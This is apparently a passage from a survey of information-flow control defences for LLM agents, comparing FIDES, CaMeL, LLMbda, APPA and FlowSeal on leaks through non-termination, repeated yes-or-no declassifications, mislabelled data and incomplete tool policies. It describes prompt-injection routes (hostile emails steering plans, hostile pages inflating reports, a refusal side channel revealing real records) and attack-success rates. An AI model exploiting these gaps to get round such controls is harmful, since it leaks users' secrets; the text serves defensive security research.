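If both runs always finish, μ and ν must be identical, so the observer learns nothing from the result. If they sometimes don't finish, μ and ν can differ. Suppose the program prints A with probability 0.6 for one secret, prints B with probability 0.4 for another, and otherwise never finishes. The theorem allows this because 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1, but it would not allow probabilities of 0.6 for both, which add up to 1.2.

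An observer can therefore still learn something from whether a program finishes. Retry loops written in LLMbda carry labels like everything else, but an operator who restarted stopped agents with other software would recreate CaMeL's second leak.

The proof doesn't seem to have made the agent less useful than competing systems. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent written in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL with its policy checks turned off. The LLMbda agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

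### Many small releases

FIDES's yes-or-no answers are a form of declassification, and their safety depends on how many the planner requests. Enough answers can reveal a whole taxpayer number. If a plan depends on thirty answers drawn from a hostile email, the email's sender can choose among about a billion courses of action.

The labels don't record how many answers a context has received, because joining a label with itself in a lattice leaves it unchanged. A context that has received thirty untrusted yes-or-no answers therefore has the same label as one that has received only one. To limit the total, the system would need a budget for each secret and each untrusted source, much as Airavat has a budget for each data set. Costa and colleagues didn't use these restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so the published results don't show how well they work.

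Garby and colleagues object that nobody examining a run can tell whether such an answer was a harmless release or a leak. LLMbda instead requires the programmer to write an explicit instruction wherever the program changes a label. Garby and colleagues also prove that using such an instruction to treat untrusted data as trusted doesn't weaken the guarantee about secrets.

APPA's child branches have the same limitation. A fixed form limits how much a child can return but doesn't ensure that the value is true, so a hostile page could make the child report a minor fault as critical. Kravchenko and colleagues therefore let the operator decide whether the parent should trust the value.

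### Getting the labels and policies right

All these guarantees depend on correct labels. FIDES can label an email with the readers listed in its address fields, but the sender may have shown it to other people. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could mark a document as trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, but the guarantee would then be only as reliable as the detector.

Labels can also miss information that an action gives away. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which someone asks an agent to clean up a list that mixes real private records with invented ones. The agent reveals which records are real by refusing to delete them, even though it writes nothing secret. The paper's defence, FlowSeal, labels records by owner and runs outside the agent's conversation, where it checks every write. It still needs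 a separate model to judge whether a proposed output reveals a protected record, and that model can make mistakes.

Somebody also has to write a policy for every tool, and Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's security depends on each policy being correct and complete. In SPA, the policies are part of the trusted computing base. Attacks can succeed when a policy omits a rule. Kravchenko and colleagues ran their office benchmark with two configurations based on FIDES, and 26% to 35% of the attacks succeeded. The policies they had written didn't express some of the benchmark's rules, such as which exact person may receive a document.

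Operators can divide up the work of labelling tools and writing policies. APPA accepts unlabelled tools and treats the labels of their results as unknown. The agent can continue until a sensitive call depends on a missing label, and APPA refuses the call if nothing can supply that label. In *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025) propose that administrators write policies once, in the database, so that the policies apply to every agent that uses it. Developers then don't have to rewrite the same rules for each agent, but the policies cover only data that passes through the database.
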